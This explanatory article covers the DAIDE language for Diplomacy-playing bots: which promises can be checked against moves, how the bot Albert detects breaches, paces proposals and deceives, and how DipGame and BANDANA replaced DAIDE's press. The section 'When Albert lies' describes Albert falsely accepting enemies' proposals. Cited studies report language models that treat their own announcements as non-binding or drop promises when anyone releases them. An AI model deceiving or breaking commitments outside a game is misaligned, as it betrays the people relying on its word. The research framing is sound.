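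Adding a date, which players can do from level 90, solves most of this. If the fleet is due in the Baltic in fall 1903, everyone can look for it in N(FAL 1903), the position at the start of the fall turn. For supply centres, a winter date is safer, as in `FOR (WIN 1904) (SCD (ENG KIE))`, because the server updates ownership after the fall moves and retreats. With `FAL`, one bot might check ownership before the fall moves and another after them.

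Even when they include a date, these promises are about outcomes, which other powers can prevent. If England attacks Kiel every turn and Germany holds it, England doesn't own Kiel in winter 1904. France can tell from the record that the arrangement failed, but it has to look at England's orders to judge whether England tried.

BANDANA's separate language leaves less room for this problem because, according to *Agent Madoff* (2019), every order commitment and demilitarised zone in a BANDANA deal includes a year and a phase. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests language models in games with English messages, avoids the problem by using one model to pick out the promises and another to check them against only the next set of orders. Every promise then gets a verdict, but a promise to help "next year" would need a different check.

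### Promises without a test

To check a promise of peace against the moves, we need to know which moves would break it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, studied Diplomacy bots that made agreements through simple protocols rather than DAIDE. They define a contract as a restriction on the actions each party may take, so a power violates it by choosing an action outside its permitted set. DAIDE's `PCE` doesn't specify a permitted set. Putting `FOR` in front of it specifies when the peace ends, but not what it forbids.

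Researchers define peace differently. For Kramár and colleagues, a power violates peace if it tries to move into a province that the other power occupies, enters or holds a supply centre that the other owns, or helps another unit do any of these. In *DipBlue*, which describes a bot that uses DipGame's language, Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis explain a peace request as a request for a cease-fire or simply for neutrality. A neutral power might still help a third party attack you, which Kramár and colleagues' definition forbids.

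Alliances (`ALY`) and debts (`XOY`) can't be checked against the moves either. An ally that never attacks the common enemy could say it was waiting for a good moment. `XOY` doesn't include an amount, so nobody can tell when a debt has been settled.

Players keep an agreement to draw if each survivor sends the server its `DRW` command, but they can't always check whether the others did. If England, France and Turkey agree to a draw, and England sends the command but the game continues, England can't tell whether France, Turkey or both failed to send theirs. If there are only two survivors, the one that sent the command knows the other didn't.

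| Arrangement | Test | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| `XDO (o)` | o ∈ O(t) for the next suitable turn t | Checkable |
| `NOT (XDO (o))` | o ∉ O(t) for that turn | Checkable |
| `DMZ` | No order in any O(t) by a listed power puts a unit into the zone or helps one enter. | Checkable, except for when units already inside must leave |
| `YDO (p) (u)` | Every order that p proposes for unit u is in O(t). | Checkable by those who saw the proposals |
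| `OCC (u)` | u ∈ N(t) for some later turn t | Checkable once a date is added |
| `SCD (p c)` | (p, c) ∈ C(y) for some later year y | Checkable once a date is added |
| `PCE` | None without a definition of peace | Not checkable |
| `ALY` | None, because it requires no act | Not checkable |
| `XOY` | None, because it has no amount | Not checkable |
| `DRW` | Every survivor sends the command in the same turn. | Not checkable for each power when three or more survive |
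| `SLO (p)` | Power p wins, but no order achieves this directly. | The result is public, but it doesn't show who kept the agreement |
| `SND`, `FWD`, `BCC` | The promised messages arrive. | Not checkable against the moves |

### What Albert counts as a breach

A bot can't leave a cell in that table blank if it has to decide whether its neighbour is still a friend. Jason van Hal, who wrote the bot Albert, listed his breach conditions in *Coding Press*:

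| Arrangement | What the other power does to breach it | Consequence in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| `PCE` | Moves or retreats into a province that contains Albert's unit or supply centre, or supports another unit into one. The same applies to an "auxiliary" province, one that borders only Albert's centres. | An act of war, which cancels all other agreements |
| `DMZ` | Moves, retreats or builds in the zone, or supports another unit into it | An act of war, which cancels all other agreements |
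| `XDO` | Doesn't do what it said it would do | None given |
| `ALY` | Nothing, because the alliance requires no activity | None |

Van Hal seems to have defined peace before Albert could negotiate it. According to the release notes, *Albert v6.0* (2013), version 3.0 tried to form alliances in games without any press and treated a move into a province that bordered only its own centres as an act of war. The token `PCE` came later, in version 5.0. Van Hal probably reused the earlier rule for recognising hostile moves to define a negotiated peace, which was reasonable because the rule had to work from the orders alone.

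The rule also changes late in the game, when *Coding Press* allows moves into auxiliary provinces, for example so that England can pass through the Mid-Atlantic to reach the Mediterranean. The notes don't define "late", so a partner can't be sure which version of the peace applies.

Albert's test for demilitarised zones is narrower than the specification's wording. Albert's listed conditions omit convoying another power's army into the zone, and units that are already inside. If a French fleet was in the Channel when Albert agreed to demilitarise the Channel, France could apparently leave the fleet there for the rest of the game without triggering any of the conditions.

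The consequences of breaking a promise also don't depend on how precise the promise is. A broken `XDO` is the easiest breach to prove, but the notes don't call it an act of war, while a breach of peace cancels everything even if the breach is disputed.

### One fleet move, judged three ways

Suppose Albert plays Italy in spring 1903. It owns Venice and has captured Trieste from Austria. Italy and Turkey have agreed on peace, `PCE (ITA TUR)`, and on an empty Ionian Sea, `DMZ (ITA TUR) (ION)`. They have also agreed on a joint attack on Budapest, in which Turkey will support an Italian army. These are the orders that matter:

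| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| `((ITA AMY TRI) MTO BUD)` | `BNC` |
| `((TUR AMY SER) SUP (ITA AMY TRI) MTO BUD)` | `SUC` |
| `((TUR FLT ALB) MTO ADR)` | `SUC` |
| `((AUS AMY BUD) HLD)` | `SUC` |
| `((AUS AMY VIE) SUP (AUS AMY BUD))` | `SUC` |

The attack failed because Austria defended Budapest with a strength of two, but Italy and Turkey both gave the orders they had promised. The dispute is about the Turkish fleet, which moved from Albania to the Adriatic Sea. The Adriatic was empty, and nobody had promised to keep out of it.

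| Agreement | Test applied | Verdict on the fleet's move |
|---|---|---|
| `DMZ (ITA TUR) (ION)` | The specification's list of forbidden orders | Kept, because the fleet did not enter the Ionian Sea |
| `PCE (ITA TUR)` | The specification | Undecided, because it doesn't define peace |
| `PCE (ITA TUR)` | Albert's conditions | Broken, because the only centres next to the Adriatic are Trieste and Venice, and Albert owns both |
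| `PCE (ITA TUR)` | The definition by Kramár and colleagues | Kept, because the Adriatic was unoccupied and is not a supply centre |

Albert's suspicion is sensible. A fleet in the Adriatic can move only to Albania, Apulia, Trieste, Venice or the Ionian Sea, so Italy is its obvious target. But Turkey could have an innocent reason, because the fleet can also support an Italian army in Trieste against an Austrian attack.

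The definition used by Kramár and colleagues can also be the stricter one. If a Turkish army enters Trieste in spring and the powers make peace before the fall, the army can capture Trieste by staying there. Kramár and colleagues forbid holding the other power's centre, but Albert's list includes only moves, retreats and supports, so it doesn't rule this out.

In the Adriatic case, Albert treats all its agreements with Turkey as cancelled, including the one about the Ionian Sea, and may send a fleet there in the fall. If the Turkish bot defines peace much as Kramár and colleagues do, it still treats both agreements as valid and will record Italy's move as the first breach, while Albert has already recorded one by Turkey. At level 80, Turkey could truthfully answer an accusation about the Adriatic with `IDK`, meaning that its promise and its moves don't conflict.

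Italy and Turkey disagree about what peace forbids, but both accept that it binds them. Language models can disagree about whether a promise is binding at all. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models announce their actions before choosing them in six repeated games. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

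### Exceptions and replacements

Turkey could have protected itself by proposing the move first, with `PRP (XDO ((TUR FLT ALB) MTO ADR))`. If Albert had accepted, van Hal's rule about conflicting agreements would have made the move a one-turn exception to the peace, which would have applied in full again in the fall.

The specification's only rule for conflicting agreements is that the later one takes precedence. Here it is unclear whether the agreements conflict, since a Turkish bot may not think that peace forbids the move. For a clearer comparison, suppose Italy and Turkey agree that a Turkish fleet may move from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea this spring. The move bounces, and in the fall Turkey orders it again without asking.

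| Rule | Is the zone in force in the fall? | Verdict on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Albert's exception rule | Yes, because the one-turn exception has ended | Breach |
| The later agreement takes precedence only while it lasts | Yes | Breach |
| The later agreement permanently replaces the earlier one | No | No breach |

The specification's wording allows either of the last two rules. "Takes precedence" suggests a temporary effect, but the editors also mention cancelling an agreement by making a conflicting one. Van Hal's rule and permanent replacement give different verdicts only if the later agreement is shorter, and only after it has ended. If the powers had agreed on the Turkish move first and the demilitarised zone second, the zone would have replaced the move under every rule.

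The exception rule fits poorly with Albert's breach conditions. If the spring move had succeeded, the zone would apply again in the fall and the fleet ought to leave. But a fleet that holds in the Ionian Sea is not moving, retreating or building there, so holding wouldn't count as a breach under Albert's conditions.

Whichever rule a bot uses, it must track which promises were still in force when the orders became final. Turkey could override the agreement by sending `FCT (NAR (DMZ (ITA TUR) (ION)))` just before the deadline, then enter the Ionian Sea without technically breaking a promise. Van Hal noted that the server may process a turn before a bot has had time to react to a message, so Italy might learn of the change too late to alter its orders.

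*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), which tests language models in scripted workplace chats, argues that only someone with standing should be able to release an agent from a promise. Smaller models kept promises even after the party owed the promise had released them, while larger models dropped promises when anyone directly said they could. In DAIDE, the party that made the promise can use `FCT` to release itself. A bot could still reasonably treat a last-minute `FCT` as a breach, but that rule would be the bot's own and not part of DAIDE.

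### When part of a package fails

Once a bot can test single arrangements, it can test a package by counting the parts that the powers keep. The powers keep an `AND` if they keep every part, an `ORR` if they keep at least one, and a `CHO` if the number they keep is within its limits. The specification doesn't discuss who is to blame when a package is broken.

When part of an `AND` agreement fails, it is natural to blame whoever controls that part. In the spring 1903 position, England and France agreed to support each other's attacks on Belgium and Kiel. If only England gives its support, France is in breach. If neither does, both are. England can't excuse itself by pointing to France's failure, because both wrote their orders in secret and neither could have been reacting to the other.

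That changes when the parts fall in different turns. Suppose France is to support England in spring and England is to return the favour in the fall. France breaks its promise in spring. Does England still owe its support? *Coding Press* treats arrangements as the sum of their parts, and on that view it does. A bot that counted breaches mechanically would then judge England as harshly as France for refusing. Human players would surely disagree. England can protect itself by making its part conditional:

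`PRP (ORR (FOR (SPR 1903) (NOT (XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) SUP (ENG FLT HEL) MTO KIE)))) (FOR (FAL 1903) (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))))`

The promise is kept if either France withholds its support in spring or England gives its own in the fall. This leaves France free to withhold its support, so if England wants to bind France too, it has to add France's promise in an `AND`. If France then failed to give its support, it would be in breach, and England would be released from its own promise.

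`ORR` makes blame harder to assign when the alternatives are actions by different powers. If England promises that its London fleet will either hold or move to Yorkshire, and the fleet does neither, England has broken its promise. But suppose England and France agree that one of them will support the other into Belgium, and neither gives support. Anyone can see from the moves that the agreement was broken, but each power can say it was waiting for the other, because the agreement didn't require either one in particular to act.

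Blame is just as unclear if the powers agree on `CHO (1 1)` and both give a support, since each can say the other should not have.

Packages can also include parts that nobody can check. Suppose England agrees to give an order `AND` to join an alliance. If it doesn't give the order, it has broken the agreement, whatever the alliance means. If it does give the order, whether it kept the agreement depends on the alliance, which nobody can check. With `ORR`, giving the order is enough to keep the agreement, but if England doesn't give it, England can claim that it kept the alliance instead. A power that wants a firm promise should therefore not accept a vague alternative to it.

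An agreement can fail even if nobody breaks it. For example, England and France might agree on an order for a German army, but Germany might give that army a different order.

### When the condition is never met

A promise of the form "if A, then B" is broken only if A happens and B does not. If A never happens, the power that made the promise has kept it without doing anything. Checking the promise therefore requires a test for A as well as for B. If England sends a message that begins `IFF (OCC (FRA FLT MAO))`, nobody can tell from any turn's moves that France will never put a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic, so the `ELS` part never takes effect. A message that begins `IFF (PCE (FRA GER))` has the same problem, and England and France may also disagree about whether France and Germany are at peace.

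In the earlier Sweden example, England's offer depends on Russia not building a fleet, which is easy to check against the winter orders. But Russia also meets the condition if it has no builds that winter. England would then owe a support even though Russia gave up nothing, because the test doesn't check whether a power could have acted.

If Russia accepts the whole message, including the threat made with `INS`, and then builds the fleet, England has, read literally, promised Russia that it will help Germany attack Sweden. Russia could then accuse England of a breach for not carrying out the threat. This undesirable result suggests that bots should track conditional threats separately from promises.

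A promise with a condition about the current turn is easy to check afterwards, but the player who made it has to act without knowing whether the condition is met. Suppose England promises to support France into Belgium this spring if France supports England into Kiel. England must write its orders before seeing France's, so it can be sure of keeping its word only by giving the support anyway. The condition then gives England no protection if France withholds its own support.

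The bot that Ferreira and colleagues describe raises its trust in a player that fulfils agreements. If a bot counted every unbroken promise as fulfilled, a power could earn trust by making conditional offers whose conditions would never come true, or by agreeing to stay out of provinces it couldn't reach. A more careful bot would raise its trust only when the other power could have broken its promise.

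## How did bots written for DAIDE use the language?

Most bots that hobbyists wrote for DAIDE did not negotiate, and the few that did kept to the lowest levels of the language. The best documented is Albert, which supported press levels 10, 20 and 30 by 2013. Its author, Jason van Hal, left notes on which messages it sends, when it lies and how it handles two faults in the protocol.

### How many bots could negotiate?

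In October 2009 Fabregues and Sierra wrote that DAIDE's protocol and syntax could be considered a standard for communication between bots, especially at level 0, "as the other levels are almost never used". They gave no figures, but David Norman had done so in his interview with Burgess in *Diplomacy World* issue 99 (2007). Of the ten bots that existed then, seven played only without press. The other three, which Norman didn't name, supported some press, but only from the bottom two levels.

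The bots did not fully support even level 10. Norman said that no bot could yet agree to a draw, although `DRW` is a level 10 token. Almost every game between bots therefore ended with one power winning alone. The server stopped the remaining games, usually after 50 game years in which no supply centre had changed hands.

In 2006 a player named Edi Birsan proposed that programmers first build bots to stand in for absent players, and only then bots that make proposals. Norman objected in *Response to "Roles of Artificial Intelligence"* that nobody knew how to write a good Diplomacy bot. The best ones might negotiate first and choose their orders to fit what they had agreed, in which case years of work on strategy alone would be wasted. DAIDE had allowed press from the start for this reason. But by the time of the interview, most programmers were following something close to Birsan's sequence,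 trying to write a bot that played well without press and expecting press to follow.

DumbBot is the standard example of a bot without press. Norman wrote it in about 15 hours, released it in April 2003 and published the source code for others to learn from. As far as Norman knew, it was the first program to win a game outright against human opponents. In that game, a four-player variant, the three people knew which power DumbBot was playing. Each seems to have decided to fight the other humans first and deal with the bot later, so DumbBot won without negotiating.

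Norman advised people who regularly beat DumbBot to try two stronger bots, R.E.D. and KissMyBot. Van Hal wrote both KissMyBot and Albert. KissMyBot may have been one of the three bots that supported press, but neither Norman's recommendation nor van Hal's comparison of the two bots in *About the AI* mentions its negotiating. Van Hal compares their tactics, explaining that Albert works out each power's best moves, repeatedly adjusts the probability that the power will choose them, and gambles more than KissMyBot does.

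Fewer DAIDE bots negotiated than later research might suggest. Wongkamjan and colleagues name Albert, SillyNegoBot and DipBlue as agents that used DAIDE's language, but SillyNegoBot and DipBlue were built on DipGame, which has its own language.

That leaves Albert as the main exception to "almost never used", and van Hal added much of its press gradually. The release notes, *Albert v6.0*, list these steps:

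| Version | What Albert could negotiate about |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | Nothing, though it formed alliances by watching the other powers' moves |
| 5.0 | `PCE` |
| 5.8 | `PCE`, `ALY`, `DMZ`, `DRW`, `SLO` |
| 5.9 | The same, with `AND` and `ORR` |
| 6.0 (March 2013) | The same, with `XDO`, `NOT` and `NAR` |

Only the last version has a date, so it isn't clear how much of this existed when Fabregues and Sierra were writing. Proposals about orders certainly came more than three years later.

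The table also shows that a level number is a poor guide to what a bot can do. Van Hal listed version 5.8 as capable of level 20, officially named "Order proposals", but it lacked `XDO`, so it couldn't propose an order. The only level 20 arrangement it had was the demilitarised zone.

Albert chose allies long before it could communicate with them. Before version 6.0, it also had to guess where other powers' units would go in order to support them, whereas `XDO` let it ask. This is the approach Norman described in the interview, in which a bot first learns to identify where cooperation would help and then gets the language to arrange it.

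Albert also earned much of its reputation in no-press games, where players can't exchange messages. Norman praised it as a very difficult opponent in these games. Researchers who trained neural networks to play without press later used version 6.0 as their benchmark (Squigs44 and ColinR, 2020, *AI bots on webDiplomacy*).

### What Albert understands and what it sends

Van Hal wrote *Coding Press* for players and programmers who wanted to understand Albert's messages. It describes how Van Hal intended Albert to behave, including some features that were still "in progress in the lab". It reports no experiments or message counts, so it can't show how often other powers accepted Albert's proposals, whether they kept their promises, or whether Albert won more games when it could talk.

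They do show that Albert understands far more than it sends:

| Token | What Albert proposes | What else it will consider |
|---|---|---|
| `PCE` | Peace between two powers | Peace among several powers, or an end to a two-power peace |
| `ALY` | An alliance of two powers against one enemy | Alliances with more members or more enemies |
| `DMZ` | A zone that binds one or two powers | Zones with more powers and provinces, or the removal of a zone |
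| `XDO` | A support order, as an offer or a request | Orders for several powers, or a promise not to give an order |
| `NAR` | Nothing specified | Cancelling an arrangement, which it usually accepts |
| `DRW` | Nothing | A draw, if its own setting for draws allows it |
| `SLO` | Nothing | Its own victory |
| `AND`, `ORR` | Nothing | Packages and alternatives |

These gaps matter most when Albert plays against copies of itself. None of the copies ever sends an `AND` or an `ORR`, so seven Alberts playing at level 30 send only messages they could have sent at level 20. They also never discuss a draw or a peace among three powers. A game against people could use more of the language, because a person can send Albert messages that it never sends itself.

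The missing `AND` handicaps Albert. If Albert were England in the 1903 position, it couldn't propose the two supports as a package, so it would risk committing to one and getting none in return. France could remove that risk by proposing the package to Albert.

Because Albert is willing to accept a `NAR`, a power can usually get out of an agreement with it just by asking. This is convenient for honest partners whose plans have changed, but it also means that a promise gives Albert little security if the other power is prepared to ask for release before breaking it.

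### How Albert opens and paces a negotiation

Van Hal calls peace "the basic start to a relationship". As England, Albert might begin by sending France:

`PRP (PCE (ENG FRA))`

It makes such offers to one power at a time. To make peace with both France and Germany, it sends two proposals, and each becomes an agreement as soon as its recipient replies `YES`. A single three-way proposal would fail if either power refused. But two separate agreements leave France and Germany free to fight each other, which may benefit England.

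Albert can then make more specific proposals. With `PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH))`, it proposes that England and France both stay out of the English Channel. Albert also proposes demilitarized zones that bind only one side, as in van Hal's example `PRP (DMZ (GER) (NTH))`. If Albert is England, it is asking Germany to stay out of the North Sea and promising nothing in return.

To avoid pestering people, Albert keeps track of the zones it has offered, within and across turns, and offers each province only twice. Van Hal doesn't specify whether it counts separately for each partner. If France refuses twice to keep the Channel empty and then changes its mind, it can propose the zone itself, and Albert will consider it.

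Albert also conducts one negotiation at a time with each power, sending a new proposal only when no proposal concerning that power is still open. If France hasn't answered an offer of peace, for example, Albert doesn't go on to ask it about the English Channel. Van Hal introduced the rule so that Albert wouldn't bombard a human player with proposals, and reported that it "seems to work". Albert delays its messages to look more human, but users can turn the delays off.

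Programmers of later bots met the same difficulty. Jordan Boyd-Graber, one of seven principal investigators in an American defence research programme on Diplomacy bots, described it to Cunningham in *Game Night*. He said that people who get no reply wait a reasonable time and may send another message or two, but not 20, and that computers do none of this. Albert followed some of these conventions because van Hal had coded them by hand.

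The rule is a disadvantage when the negotiating period is short. Suppose Albert is playing England and wants France to agree to peace, an empty English Channel and a support. If France takes two minutes over each reply, Albert needs six minutes to make the three proposals one at a time and get answers, whereas a person could send them together and let France answer in any order.

### How Albert adapts to a less capable bot

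Under the DAIDE specification, a bot may have to play above its own level, so Albert may find itself talking to one that knows only about peace. Suppose Albert, as England, proposes the empty Channel to such a bot:

| Step | From | Press | What Albert does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | England | `PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH))` | It waits for an answer. |
| 2 | France | `HUH (PRP (ERR DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH)))` | It records a rejection and ignores the position of `ERR`. |
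| 3 | France | `TRY (PRP PCE YES REJ)` | It stores the list and stops sending France other press tokens. |
| 4 | England | `PRP (PCE (ENG FRA))` | It proposes something that France can understand. |

Albert never determines why its first proposal failed, but it doesn't need to as long as the other bot sends the `TRY` that should follow a `HUH`. Without the `TRY`, Albert registers only a refusal and may offer the same zone again.

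### When Albert lies

Albert begins each game with a randomly chosen tendency to deceive. When an enemy sends it a proposal, Albert first works out its honest answer. If that answer is `REJ`, it combines its tendency with a new random number, and the result may change the answer to `YES`.

For example, if Albert is England and is fighting France, France might propose that both keep out of the English Channel. If Albert plans to move there but answers `YES`, France may leave Brest undefended.

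Van Hal doesn't describe Albert estimating what it would gain from the lie. Whether it lies seems to depend on chance and on who is asking. Albert is honest with allies and neutral powers. It doesn't yet make deceitful proposals of its own, and it doesn't lie by refusing something it means to do.

An enemy should therefore believe Albert's refusals and doubt its acceptances. Van Hal gives no rates, but a made-up example shows how much doubt might be reasonable. Suppose an enemy makes 20 proposals. Albert would honestly accept four and refuse 16, but it changes a quarter of those refusals into acceptances. It then accepts eight proposals, and half of those acceptances are lies.

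A power that Albert regards as an enemy would do better to wait for a proposal from Albert, since Albert isn't trying to deceive when it sends one, though it could still change its plans later. The other power has to guess whether Albert regards it as an enemy, because Albert doesn't announce this.

### Replies that match no open proposal

Van Hal recorded two problems with the protocol itself. The first is that a bot might receive a reply it isn't expecting, such as an answer to a proposal that nobody made or a second answer to the same proposal. Van Hal gave this problem a high priority because people could easily send such replies by accident with the DAIDE Mapper.

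Van Hal planned for Albert to ignore a second answer to the same proposal and any reply that didn't match a proposal from the current turn. Albert would say nothing because van Hal wasn't sure whether a bot is allowed to answer a reply with `HUH`.

Ignoring these replies keeps Albert's records tidy, but it can leave the two sides with different understandings of what they agreed. For example, someone playing France might click `YES` to Albert's peace proposal by mistake and immediately send `REJ`. The player would then believe there is no peace, while Albert would still have it recorded as agreed. If France then attacks, Albert will treat the attack as a breach and cancel all its other agreements with France.

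France can't easily correct the mistake with `FCT (NOT (PCE (ENG FRA)))`, because van Hal doesn't list `FCT` among the press tokens Albert understands. France would have to send a new proposal, such as `PRP (NAR (PCE (ENG FRA)))`, which Albert would probably accept.

Late replies cause a similar disagreement. If Albert offered peace in the spring, a French bot could accept in the fall and treat the two powers as at peace. Under van Hal's plan, Albert would discard the `YES` because it had made no such proposal that turn. The French bot would then keep to an agreement that Albert had not recorded.

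### Turns that end before a bot can answer

The second problem arises because a turn can end before its deadline if every player is ready. A player uses the token `GOF` to tell the server that it is ready for the turn to be processed, and `NOT (GOF)` to take that back.

Suppose every power except England is ready. England sends France a proposal and then declares itself ready. The server delivers the proposal and, because all seven powers are now ready, processes the orders. France's bot reads the message and tries to send `NOT (GOF)`, but the turn is already over. An offer of support for that turn is now useless. France might still answer a peace offer with `YES`, but the reply would arrive in the next turn, when a bot with Albert's rule would ignore it.

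Albert solves this by delaying its own `GOF` until all outstanding proposals have received a reply or 25 seconds have passed. It also answers every proposal it receives with `YES`, `REJ` or `BWX`, so that another Albert never has to wait the full 25 seconds for its reply.

This works well between Alberts but less well with other players. A bot that never replies can make Albert wait 25 seconds a turn, or more than eight minutes over 20 turns. Van Hal already thought Albert too slow for tournaments between bots, because it takes 5 to 10 seconds to choose its orders. A silent bot can help by sending an empty `TRY ()`, after which Albert should have nothing to propose to it and so no reply to wait for.

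The delay also can't guarantee that a proposal gets a response. If Albert has already declared itself ready, and a person sends it a proposal and declares readiness a moment later, the server may process the turn before Albert can respond. The `PTL` setting, which stops press a fixed time before the deadline, doesn't help because the turn ends before the deadline. A reliable solution would have to be in the server, which could cancel a power's `GOF` whenever it delivers a message to that power.

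## What did DipGame and BANDANA keep from DAIDE, and what did they replace?

DipGame and BANDANA kept DAIDE's way of running a game but replaced its way of negotiating. A bot written for either framework could play on a DAIDE server but could not read DAIDE proposals. Angela Fabregues and Carles Sierra created DipGame in 2009 at IIIA-CSIC, a Spanish artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona. Dave de Jonge and Sierra later extended it into BANDANA.

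DipGame uses many of DAIDE's three-letter words in lower case, such as `mto` for a move and `pce` for peace. Its language also has numbered levels, and Fabregues and Sierra (2011) explain in *DipGame* that they arranged these in a single sequence partly because DAIDE programmers were used to it. But the levels have different contents from DAIDE's, and a DipGame level 1 message is not valid press at any of DAIDE's formal levels.

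### Separate servers for moves and messages

A DAIDE server handles both orders and press. DipGame uses Norman's server or Parlance only for orders, with DAIDE's protocol and level 0 syntax. The players negotiate through negoServer, an instant messaging program that Fabregues and Sierra's group wrote for this purpose. According to *Facing the Challenge of Automated Negotiation with Humans* (Fabregues Vinent, 2012), negoServer also connects to the game server, but only as an observer.

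The game server therefore runs a no-press game, however much the players are talking. A DAIDE bot such as Albert could join and play, but it would never receive the other players' proposals. DAIDE's press settings, such as the one that stops press 60 seconds before the deadline, also have no effect.

Fabregues Vinent gives several reasons for not using DAIDE's negotiation language. Only a couple of bots used it. It also mixes Diplomacy vocabulary with the general elements of negotiation, so researchers can't reuse it for other problems. And its levels didn't match the topics that multi-agent systems researchers wanted to study, such as argumentation.

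BANDANA kept the separation between moves and messages. *The BANDANA Framework v1.3* (de Jonge, 2016) and IIIA-CSIC's website *BANDANA* both describe BANDANA as an extension of DipGame with a new negotiation server and a simplified language. In March 2022, IIIA-CSIC released BANDANA 2.0, which also had a new game server, so users no longer needed Norman's server or Parlance.

### DipGame's eight levels

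DipGame's language is called L. Its general part contains words such as "propose", "commit" and "believe", and a separate list defines the powers, provinces, orders and treaties of Diplomacy. Someone studying a different kind of negotiation could replace the list and keep the rest.

| DipGame level | What it adds | Nearest DAIDE level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negotiating a deal | Proposals, acceptances and rejections, about orders, peace and alliances | 10 to 30 |
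| 2. Sharing information | Statements about deals, observations, beliefs and desires | 10 and 60 |
| 3. Asking for direct information | Questions and answers | 60 |
| 4. Asking for indirect information | Questions and statements about other messages | 120 |
| 5. Sharing feelings | Very happy, happy, sad and angry | None |
| 6. Taking into account the passage of time | Dates | 90 |
| 7. Explaining | Explanations and requests for them | 130 |
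| 8. Arguing | Claims that support or attack other claims | None |

In the spring 1903 position, England and France can agree at level 1 on the attack on Belgium:

`propose(eng, fra, [Commit(fra, eng, Do(mto(Unit(fra, Region(pic, amy)), Region(bel, amy)))) Commit(eng, fra, Do(sup(Unit(eng, Region(nth, sea)), mto(Unit(fra, Region(pic, amy)), Region(bel, amy)))))])`

France commits to moving its army from Picardy to Belgium, and England commits to supporting the move with its fleet in the North Sea. This proposal requires level 30 in DAIDE because it joins two orders. Unlike the DAIDE version, the DipGame version lists in each `Commit` the power that makes the promise and then the power it makes the promise to.

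L also has `Agree`, for facts that several powers accept together. Italy and Russia would use `Agree([ita rus], pce([ita rus]))` for a peace between them. L defines peace no better than DAIDE does, so switching to L doesn't make it checkable.

### Why the two languages don't match

Polberg, Paprzycki and Ganzha state in *Developing intelligent bots for the Diplomacy game* that the DipGame and DAIDE languages do not correspond one-to-one. They don't give details, but comparing the grammars reveals many mismatches.

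DipGame's `withdraw` differs from DAIDE's `CCL`, though the two look equivalent. `CCL` cancels one particular message. `withdraw(eng, fra)` contains no deal, and Polberg and colleagues compare it to saying "bye" at the end of a chat. A translator that turned `CCL` into `withdraw` would end a whole conversation when England only wanted to take back one offer.

DipGame and DAIDE introduce logical operators at different levels. DipGame has "and" and "not" from level 1, but no "or". A bot can express "a or b" as ¬(¬a ∧ ¬b), meaning that the two won't both be false. DAIDE has `ORR` for this at level 30, and its specification discourages double negatives like the ones this DipGame formula uses.

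The largest gap is in the agreements powers can make. DipGame's list of Diplomacy terms has only two treaties, peace and alliance. It has no terms for demilitarised zones, division of supply centres or draws. To keep the English Channel empty, England and France would have to rule out each possible move into it, unit by unit. The list of orders also omits convoys, so players can't negotiate about them.

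DipGame can express things that DAIDE cannot, such as that Russia is angry, or that Turkey believes Italy and Russia are at peace. DAIDE also has no word for "because", but DipGame comes close to one at level 8. In Fabregues and Sierra's example, Russia tells England that Italy will attack Paris, and supports this conclusion with two facts: Italy is allied with Russia and wants the city.

The higher levels look less finished than the lower ones. Several examples use an arrow for "if … then", which isn't in the grammar. The arrow could be shorthand for "not (a and not b)", but the level 5 example, in which Italy asks whether an answer it gave made Russia feel sad, would still be ungrammatical, because the grammar doesn't allow a message and a feeling to be joined in one formula. One level 1 example is grammatical but impossible on the board. It has an Italian army move from Marseilles to Paris,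 which aren't adjacent, with support from a Russian unit on the "east coast" of Spain, which has only a north and a south coast.

Bots and human players both negotiated near the bottom of the hierarchy. Polberg and colleagues designed SillyNegoBot for level 1 and limited its offers to peace and alliances. They used the four feelings from level 5 in the bot's private model of the other players, but not in its messages. Fabregues and Sierra wrote a program that translates human players' typed sentences, such as "I propose you peace", into L. In 2011 it also worked only at level 1.

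### What goes into a BANDANA deal

De Jonge and Sierra cut the language down to two kinds of promise:

- An order commitment is a triple (*y*, *φ*, *o*). In phase *φ* of year *y*, the owner of the unit will submit the order *o*.
- A demilitarised zone is a quadruple (*y*, *φ*, *A*, *B*). In phase *φ* of year *y*, the powers in the set *A* will keep out of the provinces in the set *B*.

A deal is any non-empty set of these. The parties accept or reject it whole, so a deal with several elements works like a DAIDE `AND`. BANDANA drops peace and alliances, the only treaties in DipGame's vocabulary, and restores the demilitarised zone, which DipGame had left out.

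Every promise has a date, so the problems that DAIDE players have below level 90, such as an agreed retreat that becomes binding again years later, can't arise. But agreements are longer, because each zone covers only one phase. To keep the Channel empty from spring 1903 to fall 1904, England and France need a separate zone for each of the four movement phases, and more if they want to cover the retreats in between.

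Fabregues and Sierra had already noted the main argument for a small language, that the more complex the language is, the harder it is to build an agent that understands it. A bot needs a model of what peace implies to accept DAIDE's `PCE`, and of what anger implies to read DipGame's level 5. A bot considering a BANDANA deal only needs to estimate how good the position will be if certain units do certain things. This is still hard, but a Diplomacy bot must do it anyway to choose its own moves.

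A small language also makes it easier to compare negotiation algorithms fairly. De Jonge and Sierra separated negotiation from strategy in their bot D-Brane so that other researchers could combine their own negotiation algorithms with the same strategic module and compare the results. If two such algorithms defined an alliance differently, it would be hard to tell whether one had won because it negotiated better or because it interpreted its promises more loosely.

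### The Notary

BANDANA also changes how a proposal becomes an agreement. In DAIDE, each bot has to collect the replies and decide for itself when the last `YES` has arrived. BANDANA gives this job to a program called the Notary, and a deal becomes official only when the Notary sends all the parties confirmation that everyone has accepted it.

This removes several of the misunderstandings that DAIDE allows. Two bots can't disagree about whether a late acceptance counted, because there either was a confirmation or there wasn't. England and France also can't make a deal between themselves about a German army, because Germany is a party to any deal that contains an order for one of its units.

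The protocol is otherwise unstructured. Bots don't take turns, so they can propose, accept or reject at any time and have many proposals open at once. This is a change from DipGame, where two agents can't make a new proposal to each other until one of them has answered the last. It also gives bots much more freedom than Albert, which waits for an answer before sending the same power anything else.

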